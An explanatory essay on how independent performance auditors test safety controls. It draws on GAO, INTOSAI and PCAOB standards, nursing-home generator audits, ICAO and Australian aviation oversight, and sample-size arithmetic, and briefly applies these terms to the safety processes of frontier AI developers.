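# External performance audits of basic safety practices, and their application to AI developers

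## What a performance audit of safety practices is

In a performance audit, an independent auditor judges evidence against stated criteria to determine whether an organisation or programme does what it should. Governments use such audits mostly on their own programmes, for instance to learn whether a benefit reaches the people who qualify for it. The method also works for safety. For example, an auditor might arrive unannounced at a nursing home, read the log of the backup generator's monthly tests, and then ask someone to take her to the generator and start it.

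A control is a specific arrangement that prevents, detects or limits harm. The generator is a control because it limits the harm of a power cut, and the monthly test is a control because it detects a generator that will not start. The test must meet a minimum standard, which is the lowest level of practice that a law, code or commitment allows. Suppose the law requires the home to run the generator for half an hour every month, under the load it would carry in a real power cut. The home may test every week, and the auditor may think it should, but she measures it against the monthly requirement.

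An auditor inspects the generator even when the log is complete, because the generator may still not work. The auditor also needs the log, because a generator that starts on the day of the visit may have gone untested for the previous six months. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes *Government Auditing Standards*, the rules most American government auditors follow. The standards divide evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial, which here are the generator, the log and what the maintenance manager tells the auditor. GAO generally treats what auditors observe for themselves as more reliable than what they learn indirectly, and testimony from a knowledgeable, unbiased outsider as more reliable than testimony from management.

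Surprise checks are an exception to normal practice. GAO expects auditors to tell management beforehand about an audit's aims, methods and timing, unless the warning could significantly impair their ability to get evidence. GAO gives the example of an unannounced cash count. The same exception covers checking a generator test log, which someone could fill in over a weekend if warned.

An auditor cannot check everything, so she looks first for key controls. According to GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, a key control is often one whose failure could do significant damage before any other control detected it, or one that catches the failures of other controls in time. The generator test fits both descriptions. Without it, staff would discover a broken generator only when the power failed.

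### The four parts of a finding

The current edition of the American rules, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Most of GAO's changes concern how audit organisations manage the quality of their work. An auditor who reports a problem still builds the finding from four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect.

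Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares what she finds. For the generator, they are the half-hour monthly run under load. GAO lets auditors draw criteria from many sources, including laws, contracts, technical standards, expert opinion, the organisation's performance in earlier years and the performance of comparable organisations. Auditors can also use goals and policies set by the organisation's own officials, and so can hold it to a promise that no law obliged it to make. An auditor may presume that criteria prescribed by law or policy are suitable unless something suggests otherwise, but she must be able to defend any she picks herself as relevant, reliable, objective and understandable.

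The condition is what the auditor found. For example, the log might have entries for seven of the past twelve months, and the generator might start on request but cut out after four minutes. The report should state those facts rather than call the generator "poorly maintained", which the home could dispute. The gap between the criteria and the condition is the shortfall, which audit bodies also call a deficiency, a finding or noncompliance.

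The cause is the reason for the gap. Perhaps the home's one maintenance worker left in the spring, and no written procedure assigned the test to anybody else. GAO lists common causes, including badly designed policies, patchy or incorrect implementation, and factors outside management's control. It also distinguishes a breach of the rules from the underlying weakness. Here, the breach is the five missing tests, and the weakness is that testing depended on one person. If the home only promises to resume testing, the tests will stop again when the person responsible leaves. GAO suggests that auditors ask whether their evidence makes a convincing argument that the cause they name is the key one. This is hard to establish because the auditor must judge what would have happened without that cause, usually from a few days at one site.

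The effect is the harm or risk that results. In the example, no power cut has happened yet, but if one did, residents who rely on electrical equipment to breathe would lose it within minutes. GAO accepts potential effects as well as actual ones. Safety audits rely heavily on potential effects because a good audit takes place before an accident. When an effect is only potential, management's easiest reply is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

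A finding need not contain all four elements, because auditors develop each one only as far as the audit's objectives require. If the objective is to establish the present state of the generators, the auditors can stop at the condition. A reader may then not learn from the report why generators fail, even though the audit met its objective.

### The international standard

Outside the United States, the main reference is the *ISSAI 3000 Performance Audit Standard* (2019), published by INTOSAI, the international association of the offices that audit national governments. Its members may adopt the standard directly or write their own on the same principles. INTOSAI defines performance auditing as an "independent, objective and reliable examination" of whether government activities and organisations follow the principles of economy, efficiency and effectiveness, and whether there is room for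 improvement. Economy concerns the price of inputs, efficiency the amount of output they produce, and effectiveness whether the activity achieves its aim. A safety audit is mostly about effectiveness. A home that buys a cheap generator and runs it on very little fuel does well on economy and efficiency, but the generator is ineffective if it stalls.

INTOSAI requires the auditor to choose a result-oriented, problem-oriented or system-oriented approach, or to combine them. In a result-oriented audit, she checks whether the programme reached its stated aim, for example by counting how many homes in the region have a working generator. In a problem-oriented audit, she starts from an acknowledged problem, such as several generators failing in a storm, and looks for the causes. Her conclusions then rest more on that analysis than on a comparison with criteria. In a system-oriented audit, she examines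 how the work is managed, such as whether someone is responsible for testing the generators and whether a manager reads the results. INTOSAI considers this last approach useful even when people disagree about what the problem is or have never clearly stated the outcome they want. It therefore suits young industries, where people may not agree on what a safe outcome looks like but do agree that a company should know who has access to its systems.

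INTOSAI is also more open than GAO about how often criteria are missing. It warns that performance audits typically lack the unequivocal criteria that other kinds of audit can have, and that the auditor may have to develop criteria from knowledge of good practice, sometimes during the audit. The auditor must discuss the criteria with the audited organisation so that both sides know what they are, but the auditor makes the final choice.

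### Examinations that resemble it

Several other kinds of examiner might visit the same nursing home and take an interest in the same generator.

A financial auditor checks whether the home's accounts fairly present its finances. She would want to know that the generator exists and that the home has recorded it at the right value. She would care whether it starts only so far as that affects its value.

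Accountants also offer attestation, in which they report on someone else's assertion, such as the home owner's claim that staff tested the generator every month. Attestation services differ in assurance, the degree of confidence that an audit conclusion justifies. GAO distinguishes an examination, which gives reasonable assurance (the same level as an audit of financial statements), from a review, which gives only limited assurance. In a lighter service, called agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out a list of specific steps and reports the results without an opinion. The parties who agreed to the list are responsible for whether the steps were enough. An owner who buys only this service can still truthfully announce that outsiders have checked the generator. A performance audit doesn't require a prior assertion, because the auditor does the measuring herself. If management keeps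 her out of the generator room and this prevents her from meeting the standards, GAO requires her to disclose which requirements she could not follow and how that affected the assurance she can give.

A performance audit most closely resembles a regulator's inspection. An inspector may check the same log and start the same engine as an auditor. But the inspector works for the body that enforces the rule and checks whether a particular home complies today, and that body can usually order repairs or impose a fine. A performance auditor typically has no such powers. She makes recommendations, investigates causes, and often compares many homes to draw conclusions about all of them. The distinction is blurry in practice, and GAO counts anyone who does audit work under its standards as an auditor, including people whose job title is inspector.

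In certification, a certifier compares a product or management system with a published standard and, if it passes, vouches for it for a fixed period. Accreditation is a judgement that an institution, such as a hospital or laboratory, is competent to do its work, and certifiers may need it too. The result of either is close to a yes or no, whereas the result of a performance audit is an account of what is wrong and why. Practitioners from similar organisations carry out peer reviews. Nuclear power companies, for example, send teams of engineers to one another's plants. Peers know where to look, and hosts tend to be candid with them, partly because the report usually stays private.

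An internal audit can follow the same steps as an external performance audit, including the four-part finding. The two differ in who employs the auditor and who reads the report. GAO describes an internal audit organisation as one that answers to senior management and the board (or whoever else governs the organisation) and generally does not report to outsiders, whereas an external one does. The nursing home's own auditor might therefore find the dead generator first, and the residents' families might never hear of it.

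Finally, a laboratory can test the product itself, for example by running a generator of the same model for a thousand hours and publishing the failure rate. The result is useful to someone buying a generator, but it doesn't show whether this home keeps fuel in the tank.

### Who carries out the audits, and on whom

National audit offices do much of this work. In the United States they share it with inspectors general, who work inside federal agencies but report to outsiders as well as to the agency's management. A 1978 law requires inspectors general to follow GAO's standards in their audits. States and cities have their own auditors. Some international bodies also audit governments. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, examines how well its member states oversee aviation safety.

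Private firms take part in performance audits mainly as contractors. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) hires firms for some of its performance audits, but an ANAO executive remains responsible for the quality of each one. Its manual describes performance auditing as the "almost exclusive domain of Auditors-General" and notes that it differs extensively from the compliance and controls work that private firms commonly do, although the underlying framework is the same. If Australia is typical, a private company that wanted a performance audit of its safety practices would find many firms experienced in assurance but far fewer experienced in performance auditing. No rule prevents such an audit, however. Auditors must follow GAO's standards where a law, contract or grant requires it, and other auditors can choose to adopt them.

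The organisation under audit may be the operator, which runs the dangerous or protective equipment, or the regulator that oversees the operator. INTOSAI allows the party responsible for the subject of an audit to have an operative role, a supervisory role or both. At the nursing home, the auditor checks whether the generator works. At the state agency that inspects nursing homes, she checks whether inspectors visit on schedule, notice broken generators and return to confirm the repair. Her evidence at the agency is mostly inspection files and dates. If the agency passed the home last month although the generator had been broken since the winter, she has a finding against both.

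Neither audit can replace the other. An agency may carry out every inspection the law requires and the homes may still be unsafe, because the law requires too little. In that case, INTOSAI tells the auditor to examine whether shortcomings in the law, or in how officials apply it, have kept the programme from meeting its objectives, without questioning the legislature's intentions. An audit of ten homes may find ten broken generators without explaining why the agency missed them all. Audit offices' mandates also differ, and many offices can audit a public agency but have no right to enter the private businesses it supervises.

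### The terms at an AI company

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Its basic safety processes are controls in the same sense as the generator test. Access control limits which people and programs can read, copy or change a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Isolation of test environments keeps a model under test from reaching the internet or the company's other systems, for instance by blocking the network connection. Monitoring means recording what models and staff do and reviewing the records soon enough to act on them. At a release decision, named people compare test results with the conditions the company has set and then approve, delay or refuse the launch. Incident reporting means telling managers about failures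 and, where the rules require it, telling outside authorities. Many developers describe some of these processes in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Outsiders who test a model for dangerous abilities do the same job as the laboratory in the generator example. A performance auditor would instead ask whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, and whether anyone with the power to stop the release read the results. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff, could do either job.

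## How minimum standards are turned into questions an auditor can answer

Before an inspector can check a broad aim such as keeping residents safe from fire, someone must break it down into specific requirements. The rule on fire drills in American nursing homes is an example.

Federal law requires nursing homes that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, to protect their residents' health and safety. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs both programmes, writes the regulations. Its fire regulation requires homes to follow the Life Safety Code, published by the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body. CMS then lists the applicable requirements on a form, the Fire Safety Survey Report, and gives each one a number called a K-tag. For example, K-712 requires a home to hold a fire drill on every shift in every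 quarter, and each drill must include a fire alarm signal and simulated emergency conditions.

A home with three shifts must therefore hold twelve fire drills a year. If the log has no night drill from April through June, the state inspector cites the home under K-712, without having to judge how well the night staff would cope with a fire.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audits of Nursing Home Life Safety and Emergency Preparedness in Eight States* (2022) describes this chain and the audits that used it. The office is the inspector general for the federal health department, which includes CMS. Its auditors also checked a rule that the fire safety form omits, because they considered it integral to residents' safety. The rule, from another part of the same regulation, requires that residents be able to call staff from their beds, toilets and baths.

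Federal rules can also lag behind the code. In 2016 CMS adopted the 2012 edition of the Life Safety Code. The association's improvements to the code do not bind nursing homes under federal rules until CMS adopts them.

### Rules, outcomes and promises

Separate federal rules on emergency preparedness cover backup generators. They contain three kinds of criteria, and each allows an auditor to conclude something different.

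A prescriptive rule states what an organisation must do. For example, care homes must check their generators weekly, run them under load monthly and test any diesel fuel annually. An auditor can say with confidence whether a home complied, and two auditors who read the same log should agree. But compliance doesn't establish that the home would get through a power cut, because a generator can pass every test and still be too small to heat the building.

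An outcome rule states the result an organisation must achieve. For example, a home's backup power must keep temperatures at a level that protects residents' health and safety. The undersized generator fails this rule, and the HHS Office of Inspector General did report generators that could not run the heating or air conditioning. With an outcome rule, the auditor gets closer to what matters to residents but has to use more judgement. Homes should plan to keep their generators fuelled "as necessary", for instance, and CMS sets no general number of days. The Federal Emergency Management Agency considers three days of emergency supplies sufficient, but the auditors did not hold homes to that figure because CMS had not made it a requirement. They judged each home's fuel on all the applicable criteria together, and a home could dispute that judgement more easily than a gap in a log.

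The third kind of criteria is an organisation's own written commitments. Each home must write an emergency plan based on an assessment of its own risks, and an auditor can then check whether the home follows the plan. She can conclude that the home keeps its commitments, but not that they are good ones. Several homes' plans contained the same sentence about "a rigorously maintained generator", and one of those homes had no generator. AI developers' safety frameworks are also criteria of this kind.

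An organisation can also rewrite its commitments. Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), had a manual that told its inspection teams to hold formal discussions of each operator's performance every one, six or twelve months, depending on risk. When the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audited CASA, it found no records of these discussions. CASA explained that the requirement had suited an earlier regional structure, and in January 2022 it published a new edition of the manual that omitted the requirement. The change may have been sensible, but an auditor who arrived a year later and checked CASA only against the manual would have found no shortfall, even if the teams were working exactly as before.

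### Maturity levels

A maturity model replaces a single pass-or-fail standard with several minimums, each stricter than the last. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, publishes one for the Essential Eight, a set of basic controls against computer intrusions. The eight are patching applications, patching operating systems, requiring more than a password to log in, restricting administrators' privileges, controlling which programs can run, restricting Microsoft Office macros, locking down applications such as web browsers, and keeping backups.

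The directorate defines each level by the kind of attacker it should stop. Level one is meant to stop attackers who use widely available tools against whichever target is easiest. Level two is meant to stop those who will put more time into a particular target, and level three those who adapt to their target and rely less on public tools. An organisation that falls short of level one is at level zero.

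Each level then becomes a list of requirements that an auditor can test. In the model's November 2023 edition, for example, level one requires that ordinary user accounts be unable to change or delete backups. Level two extends this to privileged accounts, except those of backup administrators. At level three, even backup administrators must be unable to change or delete a backup until its retention period ends. An auditor can test these requirements by logging in with each type of account and trying to change or delete a backup.

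The directorate advises organisations to reach the same level on all eight controls before they go higher on any of them. A department at level three on seven controls and level zero on backups has not reached level one across the eight, even though its average is above 2.6. This is a reasonable way to judge defences because an attacker can choose the weakest control. However, a level contains little information, since a department that misses level two by one requirement gets the same label as one that barely meets level one.

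### How ICAO scores a country

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) instead uses a percentage in its audits of national aviation oversight. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, explains the method.

ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions, 790 of them in the edition used in those years. Each question belongs to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and to one of eight critical elements, the parts a national oversight system needs. Five of the elements are things a country must set up: aviation law, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified technical staff, and guidance and tools for those staff. The other three are the work the authority then does: licensing and certification, surveillance (inspections and other continuing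 checks), and resolving the safety problems it finds.

Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, can skip questions about aircraft manufacture. The burden of proof is on the country. If ICAO cannot obtain sufficient evidence of compliance, it issues a finding and marks the question not satisfactory. One finding may describe several deficiencies, and the country must resolve all of them before ICAO will change the mark. ICAO then calculates the country's effective implementation score:

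Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Every applicable question counts equally, so a country can score high overall despite a serious gap. Suppose a country answers 192 of 200 applicable questions satisfactorily, for a score of 96%. If all eight failures concern resolving safety problems, an element with 16 questions, the country scores 50% on that element. Its inspectors find cracked parts and tired pilots, but the authority lacks half of what it needs to get such problems fixed. If the eight failures were instead on unrelated questions about out-of-date manuals, the country would still score 96% overall.

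ANAO later reported that Australia scored 83.38% overall in 2008, but only 51.14% on the qualifications and training of its technical staff.

ICAO publishes results by element and by area, so a careful reader can find such gaps. It also calculates a separate score from priority questions, which cover matters that significantly affect operational safety, and tells countries with a low priority score to act urgently. The priority score helps, but it is still a percentage, so one very serious failure barely lowers it.

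ICAO's *Effective implementation (EI)*, which defines the indicator, notes that the audit questions behind the score cover only a sample of the agency's standards. It also classes the score as a measure of activity rather than outcomes, so a country's score does not show how many accidents it has had. Experts who reviewed the programme for ICAO found that some questions were unrelated to safety oversight, and warned that these changed what the score reflected.

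ICAO has also tried maturity levels, which auditors used for a set of 80 questions on national safety programmes, separate from the 790. For the 2024 edition of its questions, ICAO went back to satisfactory or not satisfactory on this subject, for consistency.

The latest worldwide average, published by ICAO in July 2026, is 69% for 2025. Across the 159 countries in ICAO's ten-year comparison, the average rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024. At the end of 2024, countries averaged 78.3% on having an aviation law and 57.1% on resolving the safety problems they found.

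### Two verdicts on one regulator

In 2022, ANAO concluded that CASA's planning and conduct of surveillance were "partly effective". CASA agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations. But it pointed out that ICAO had scored Australia 96.25% on surveillance obligations in a 2017 assessment, and said the new findings did not invalidate that result.

CASA was right about that, because the two audits used different criteria and looked at different years. ICAO compared Australia's arrangements in 2017 with international standards. ANAO asked whether CASA had an appropriate approach to surveillance, whether it monitored compliance effectively and reviewed its own work, and whether it reported regularly to its board and the government. ANAO's audit covered July 2018 to December 2021. On the first day of that period, CASA began using a new method of choosing which operators to inspect, so ICAO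 could not have seen it in operation.

Much of the Australian audit compared CASA's practice with its own rules. CASA's risk manual required staff to consider both how likely an accident was and how bad it would be, but CASA sorted operators into three priority groups by consequence alone. CASA replied that the minister expected it to focus on the travelling public, which made consequences a key factor. ANAO noted that the regulators in New Zealand and Canada also used likelihood, and recommended that CASA either do so too or establish clearly why it did not.

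The auditors also counted the surveillance events CASA completed, which fell from 1,121 in 2017–18 to 769 in 2020–21. The pandemic explains part of the fall, but the auditors found that the decline had begun earlier. By June 2021 CASA was late with its own risk assessments of 21% of the operators and other organisations it supervised. It also had no process for checking the quality of its surveillance.

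ICAO's questions could not have revealed a decline that came after 2017. The audit office still found that CASA's approach "largely complies" with international standards. The national audit was more useful to someone boarding an Australian flight in 2022, because it was recent and examined how much surveillance CASA carried out. The ICAO score was better for comparing Australia with other countries.

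Old scores are a general problem, because a five-year-old result may be well out of date. ICAO compared countries' latest audit scores with their previous ones and found 50 increases and 39 decreases, with the decreases averaging about 15 points. In the audit programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official in charge described a "clear need" to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO had made no formal decision.

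### When there is nothing to cite

Sometimes an auditor sees a danger that no requirement covers. Furnaces and boilers that burn fuel can give off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people cannot smell. When the HHS Office of Inspector General published its report in 2022, CMS required carbon monoxide detectors only in nursing homes with fireplaces that burned solid fuel (K-525), and state laws varied widely.

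The auditors found 30 homes in California, Texas, Missouri and Iowa that had fuel-burning appliances but no detectors. No state or local law required detectors in those homes, so the auditors could not report any deficiencies, even though sleeping residents faced the same danger as in states that required detectors. In New York and Illinois, where state law did require them, the auditors reported 12 deficiencies.

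Of the four parts of a finding, the auditors had a condition and a potential effect but no criteria. So they recorded the 30 homes in footnotes and recommended that CMS propose a rule requiring detectors in every home with fuel-burning appliances or an attached garage. CMS agreed to consider it. The auditors could name technical standards for installing the detectors, and GAO allows auditors to use such standards as criteria, but these audits were meant to assess compliance with CMS's requirements. If the objective had been to assess whether residents were adequately protected from poisoning, the auditors could have reported the 30 homes as findings.

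Even where the law required detectors, state inspectors in New York and Illinois did not consistently check for them, sometimes because the federal form did not require it and sometimes because the job belonged to another agency.

### When the minimum becomes the target

Critics of minimum standards object that people who know what an auditor will check may do little beyond that. Two of the audits offer some evidence for this.

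CASA told its board what percentage of planned surveillance it had completed, but not whether the surveillance worked. In September 2020, staff trying to meet the year's target received advice to replace some detailed audits with shorter ones if a risk assessment supported the change. Between 2017–18 and 2020–21, inspectors' effort fell by 25% on detailed surveillance and by 31% on the less detailed kind, so ANAO's figures do not show a general shift to lighter work. Such advice could still lead staff to make a habit of doing whatever counts towards the target.

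Between 2014 and 2024, ICAO's average scores on the five elements that countries must set up rose by 9.6 points, while the average for resolving safety problems rose by only 2. Governments may have improved what was easiest to prove with documents, or they may have worked in a sensible order, since a country needs laws and trained inspectors before it can enforce anything.

The main reply to the objection is that many organisations have not reached the minimum. In the nursing-home audits, 150 of 154 homes fell short of at least one requirement, although CMS pointed out that the auditors had chosen homes partly for their poor records. A home with blocked exits becomes safer when its manager clears them, even if only to pass the next inspection. Auditors can also make the minimum harder to meet with paperwork alone. In 2026 ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish whether a process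 formally exists from its "meaningful application in practice".

The objection is stronger for organisations that already do more than the rules require. A home that tests its generator every week could cut back to once a month, and no auditor could write a finding about it. Maturity levels help, because an organisation that cuts back loses its level. But they too apply only to controls that someone has thought to list. In 2022, a home with a faulty boiler and no carbon monoxide detector could have met every federal fire requirement.

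## How auditors test whether a safety control exists and works

Suppose a company owns 500 nursing homes, each with one generator, and says that its staff run every generator under load every month. That would be 6,000 tests a year. An auditor cannot watch them all, and most of the tests she is auditing took place before she arrived. She can still reach a conclusion about all 6,000 if she first defines the control and when it should operate, then tests its design, confirms that it is in place, tests its operation, and finally records any deviations.

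### Defining the control and its occasions

A deviation occurs when staff do not carry out a control as required. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025), a guide to auditing federal agencies' accounts, gives the example of an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled. The manual's method suits generators just as well.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) report *Most Nursing Homes Throughout the United States Do Not Have Adequate...* (2026), nursing homes must run their generators under load for half an hour twelve times a year, at intervals of 20 to 40 days. A 20-minute test is therefore a deviation, and so is a full test 45 days after the previous one. The auditor should decide whether a log with dates but no durations also counts as a deviation before she sees any results, because afterwards she may be tempted to excuse near misses.

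Next she lists every occasion when a test was due. Auditors call this list the population. She should build it from the calendar and a list of the company's homes, not from the log of completed tests, because a sample drawn from the log could never include a missed test. GAO also tells auditors to check that the population is complete. A home that the company bought in March, for instance, may not yet be on head office's list.

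The auditor must also decide whether 500 homes make up one population or several. According to GAO, this depends on how uniform the controls are, whether local managers can change them, how closely central management supervises, and whether readers need a separate conclusion for each place. If 80 of the homes still follow a previous owner's procedures, she should sample those homes separately.

### Design first, then operation

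In a test of design, auditors check whether a control would meet its purpose if staff carried it out as described. Suppose the company's procedure requires staff to run each generator's engine for half an hour but does not mention connecting a load. Even if every home followed the procedure, the company wouldn't know whether its generators could power the lights and alarms.

GAO's *Chapter 7: Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, from an older edition of its auditing standards, distinguishes problems of design from problems of operation. A control is deficient in design if it is missing, or if it would not achieve its aim even when it works as designed. It is deficient in operation if the design is sound but staff do not follow it, or if the person who carries it out lacks the necessary authority or qualifications. The distinction affects the remedy, because more training will not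 help staff who already follow a bad procedure.

Auditors often test design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one case from beginning to end. *Auditing Standard No. 5*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, describes how to do this for financial transactions. The auditor uses the same documents as the staff and questions the staff at each important point. At a nursing home, she might follow the June generator test from the reminder in the maintenance worker's calendar to the run, the log entry and the manager's review. She would also ask the worker what he does if the engine stalls. Federal rules require the generator to take over within ten seconds of a power failure. If the company's standard log has no column for that time, she has visited only one home but found a gap that probably affects all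 500.

If a control is poorly designed, auditors have little reason to test its operation, since even a complete record of useless tests would not show that the control works. Under GAO's manual, auditors test operation only for controls that are suitably designed and in place.

To confirm that a control is in place, the auditor checks that the homes have what she read about at head office. Each home should have a generator, a current copy of the procedure, and a named person responsible for following it. A single visit can confirm this for one home on the day of the visit.

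The test of operation then covers a period, in this case a year. PCAOB notes that tests give more evidence when they cover a longer period, and when they are closer to the date of the conclusion. If the auditor checks January to June and reports in December, she has to find out what changed after June. If a new maintenance contractor started in September, she would have reason to check the autumn too.

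### What each kind of evidence can miss

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people about the control, observing it, inspecting documents, and re-performing it, which means the auditor repeats the control herself.

Interviews come last because even honest people can be wrong. A manager may believe that the tests happen because nobody has told her otherwise. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective. Surveys have the same weakness. In HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Reported Wide-Ranging Challenges Preparing for Public Health Emergencies*, an estimated 77% of homes reported difficulties with activities meant to meet residents' needs in an emergency. This helps auditors learn what homes find hard, but not whether a particular generator starts. Auditors still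 need interviews to learn what a log does not record, such as why nobody ran a scheduled test.

An auditor who watches a worker perform a test learns whether the worker knows how to do it. But she sees only one occasion, and people tend to be more careful when someone is watching.

Documents cover the months when the auditor wasn't there, but someone can fill in a log without running the generator. A manager may have signed the log, but according to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body that represents audit firms, checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" about the control's effectiveness. The auditor should look for signs that the reviewer did some work, such as a query about an odd reading and the reply. She can also compare the log with a record that the maintenance worker did not write. Twelve half-hour tests should add at least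 six hours to the generator's hour meter, so if it has advanced by only two, the log is wrong.

PCAOB's ranking and GAO's general preference for direct observation over indirect evidence appear to conflict, but only because the two bodies are addressing different questions. An auditor who watches a generator start has better evidence about that start than any log could provide, but almost no evidence about the rest of the year, which is mostly what a test of operation covers.

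Safety auditors also depend on physical inspection, which is absent from PCAOB's list for financial controls. They can read the fuel gauge and the date of manufacture, check that the generator room has a fire-rated door, and trace which circuits the generator supplies. These facts are hard to fake, but they don't show that the generator will start, even if its engine is clean and its tank is full.

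For re-performance, the auditor has the generator run under load for half an hour and times how long it takes to supply power. She can also repeat the manager's review by checking whether she would have passed a past test based on its raw readings. If staff passed a test in June despite a low voltage reading, she learns that they carry out the test but don't act on the results. Re-performance is the most convincing evidence on the PCAOB's list, but also the most disruptive, because testing the generator interrupts the power in a home full of residents. Like observation, it covers only one occasion.

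Some generators start automatically on a timer. The PCAOB generally considers an automated control less risky than one that depends on a person, as long as the controls over the computer system it runs on are effective. The auditor would then spend less time checking the log and more time checking who can change the timer and whether anyone is alerted when the engine fails to start.

### What an unannounced visit adds

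With a week's notice, staff at the home can fill the fuel tank, clear boxes from the generator room and complete the log, but they can't replace a 50-year-old generator or rewire the building. An unannounced visit therefore improves the evidence on fuel much more than the evidence on the generator's age or the building's wiring.

An unannounced visit also lets the auditor choose when to come. On a Sunday night she can ask whoever is on duty to show her what happens when the power fails, and the answer may be quite different from the one the maintenance manager would give on a Tuesday morning. But the person with the key may be away, and the auditor may have to come back for the records.

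Auditors can surprise a company even on an announced visit. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the type, timing and extent of their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. An auditor can agree on a date with a nursing-home company without revealing which homes and which months she will check.

### How many occasions to check

Suppose staff miss 5% of the company's tests, or 300 of the 6,000. If the auditor picks one occasion at random, the chance that she finds a proper test is 0.95. If she picks two, the chance that she finds proper tests on both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For n occasions, the chance is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows.

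She wants n to be large enough that a clean sample would be unlikely if staff really missed that many tests. This requires two choices. The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate she is willing to accept, and the confidence level fixes how small the chance of a falsely clean sample must be. With a tolerable rate of 5% and 95% confidence, 0.95ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the general formula:

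n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable rate)

Here that is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95), or −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, which is 58.4. The auditor rounds up to 59. If she picks 59 occasions at random and finds a proper test on every one, she can report with 95% confidence that staff miss fewer than 5% of tests. (For the same two choices GAO prints 58, which by this formula gives 94.9%.)

The size of the population hardly affects the sample size needed. For a company with 600,000 tests a year, an auditor would also need to sample 59. GAO's sample sizes assume a population of more than 5,000, and it says that a smaller population generally makes little difference unless the sample is over a tenth of it. A single home has only twelve tests a year, so an auditor would check them all.

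The two choices matter far more. For tests of controls, GAO generally uses 90% confidence, which requires 45 items. It uses this level because auditors also learn about controls from interviews, observation and walkthroughs. For tests of compliance with the law, it suggests 80% confidence and 32 items if an agency's compliance controls seem effective, and 95% confidence if they do not. These choices are matters of judgement and cannot be derived from the formula. A finding of "no deviations" is hard to interpret without knowing how many occasions the auditor checked.

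A clean sample also doesn't prove that staff ran every test. If they missed 3% of tests, an auditor who checked 59 scheduled tests would still find no misses about one time in six. The same 3% deviation rate could mean that most homes occasionally skip a month or that 15 homes never test at all. In the second case, the residents of those 15 homes may be relying on generators that don't work.

### When one test is missing

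Suppose the auditor finds 58 proper tests and one home with no record for August. One deviation in 59 is 1.7%, well under 5%, so the company will probably say it has passed.

Finding one deviation in a sample of 59 does not show, at 95% confidence, that the true deviation rate is below 5%, the rate the auditor considers unacceptable. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no deviations would be 4.8% and the chance of finding exactly one would be 15.1%, so a result this good would occur about 20% of the time. The auditor can therefore report that the rate is below 5% with only about 80% confidence. At 95% confidence, she can say only that it is below about 7.8%.

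To accept one deviation and keep 95% confidence, she needs a sample in which finding either none or one would be unlikely at a 5% rate:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no deviations and the second is the chance of exactly one. The sum is 5.2% with 92 occasions and just below 5% with 93. The same reasoning gives the sample size for two deviations. GAO publishes slightly different figures because it uses 90% confidence.

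| Deviations the auditor will accept | Sample at 95% confidence | GAO's sample at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45 |
| 1 | 93 | 78 |
| 2 | 124 | 105 |

If an auditor finds one missed test in the first 59 occasions, then checks another 34 and passes the company if those are all clean, the company gets two chances to pass. At a true rate of 5%, it has a 4.8% chance of passing on the first 59 and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, for a total of about 7.5%. The auditor would claim 95% confidence but have 92.5%, and the gap would grow if she kept extending the sample after each new missed test. GAO tells auditors not to enlarge a sample after a bad result and then judge it by the same tables. An auditor who expects an occasional missed test should choose a sample of 93 at the start and check all of it, even if the first 59 are clean.

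She also has to find out what happened in August. GAO lists changes in key staff, seasonal swings in workload and human error among the usual reasons for deviations. If the maintenance worker was ill for a month, the problem may be small. If he left and nobody replaced him, the September and October tests are probably missing too. If the home says it ran the test but lost the page, GAO requires her to count a deviation unless she can confirm the test another way, such as from the hour meter. This prevents a home from passing by losing its records.

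Under GAO's rule for operational controls, an auditor who planned for no deviations in a sample of 45 and found one should conclude that the control is not effective. PCAOB says that a control can be effective even if it doesn't work every time. The two positions are compatible if GAO's conclusion is about the evidence from the sample. One deviation doesn't prove that staff miss more than 5% of tests, but it means the auditor can't rule that out at the confidence level she planned.

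### Judgement samples and statistical samples

This arithmetic works only if the auditor picks occasions at random. Auditors often use a judgement sample instead, choosing the items themselves, usually because they expect to find problems there. For example, HHS OIG used risk factors to choose 20 of Oklahoma's 296 nursing homes for an audit.

A judgement sample is efficient for finding problems. If 15 of 500 homes never test their generators, an auditor who starts with homes that have just lost their maintenance staff may find several of the 15 in a week, while a random sample of 59 occasions would probably include only one or two from them. The PCAOB also points out that concluding a control has failed takes less evidence than concluding it works. A few dead generators are enough to show that a company's testing is unreliable.

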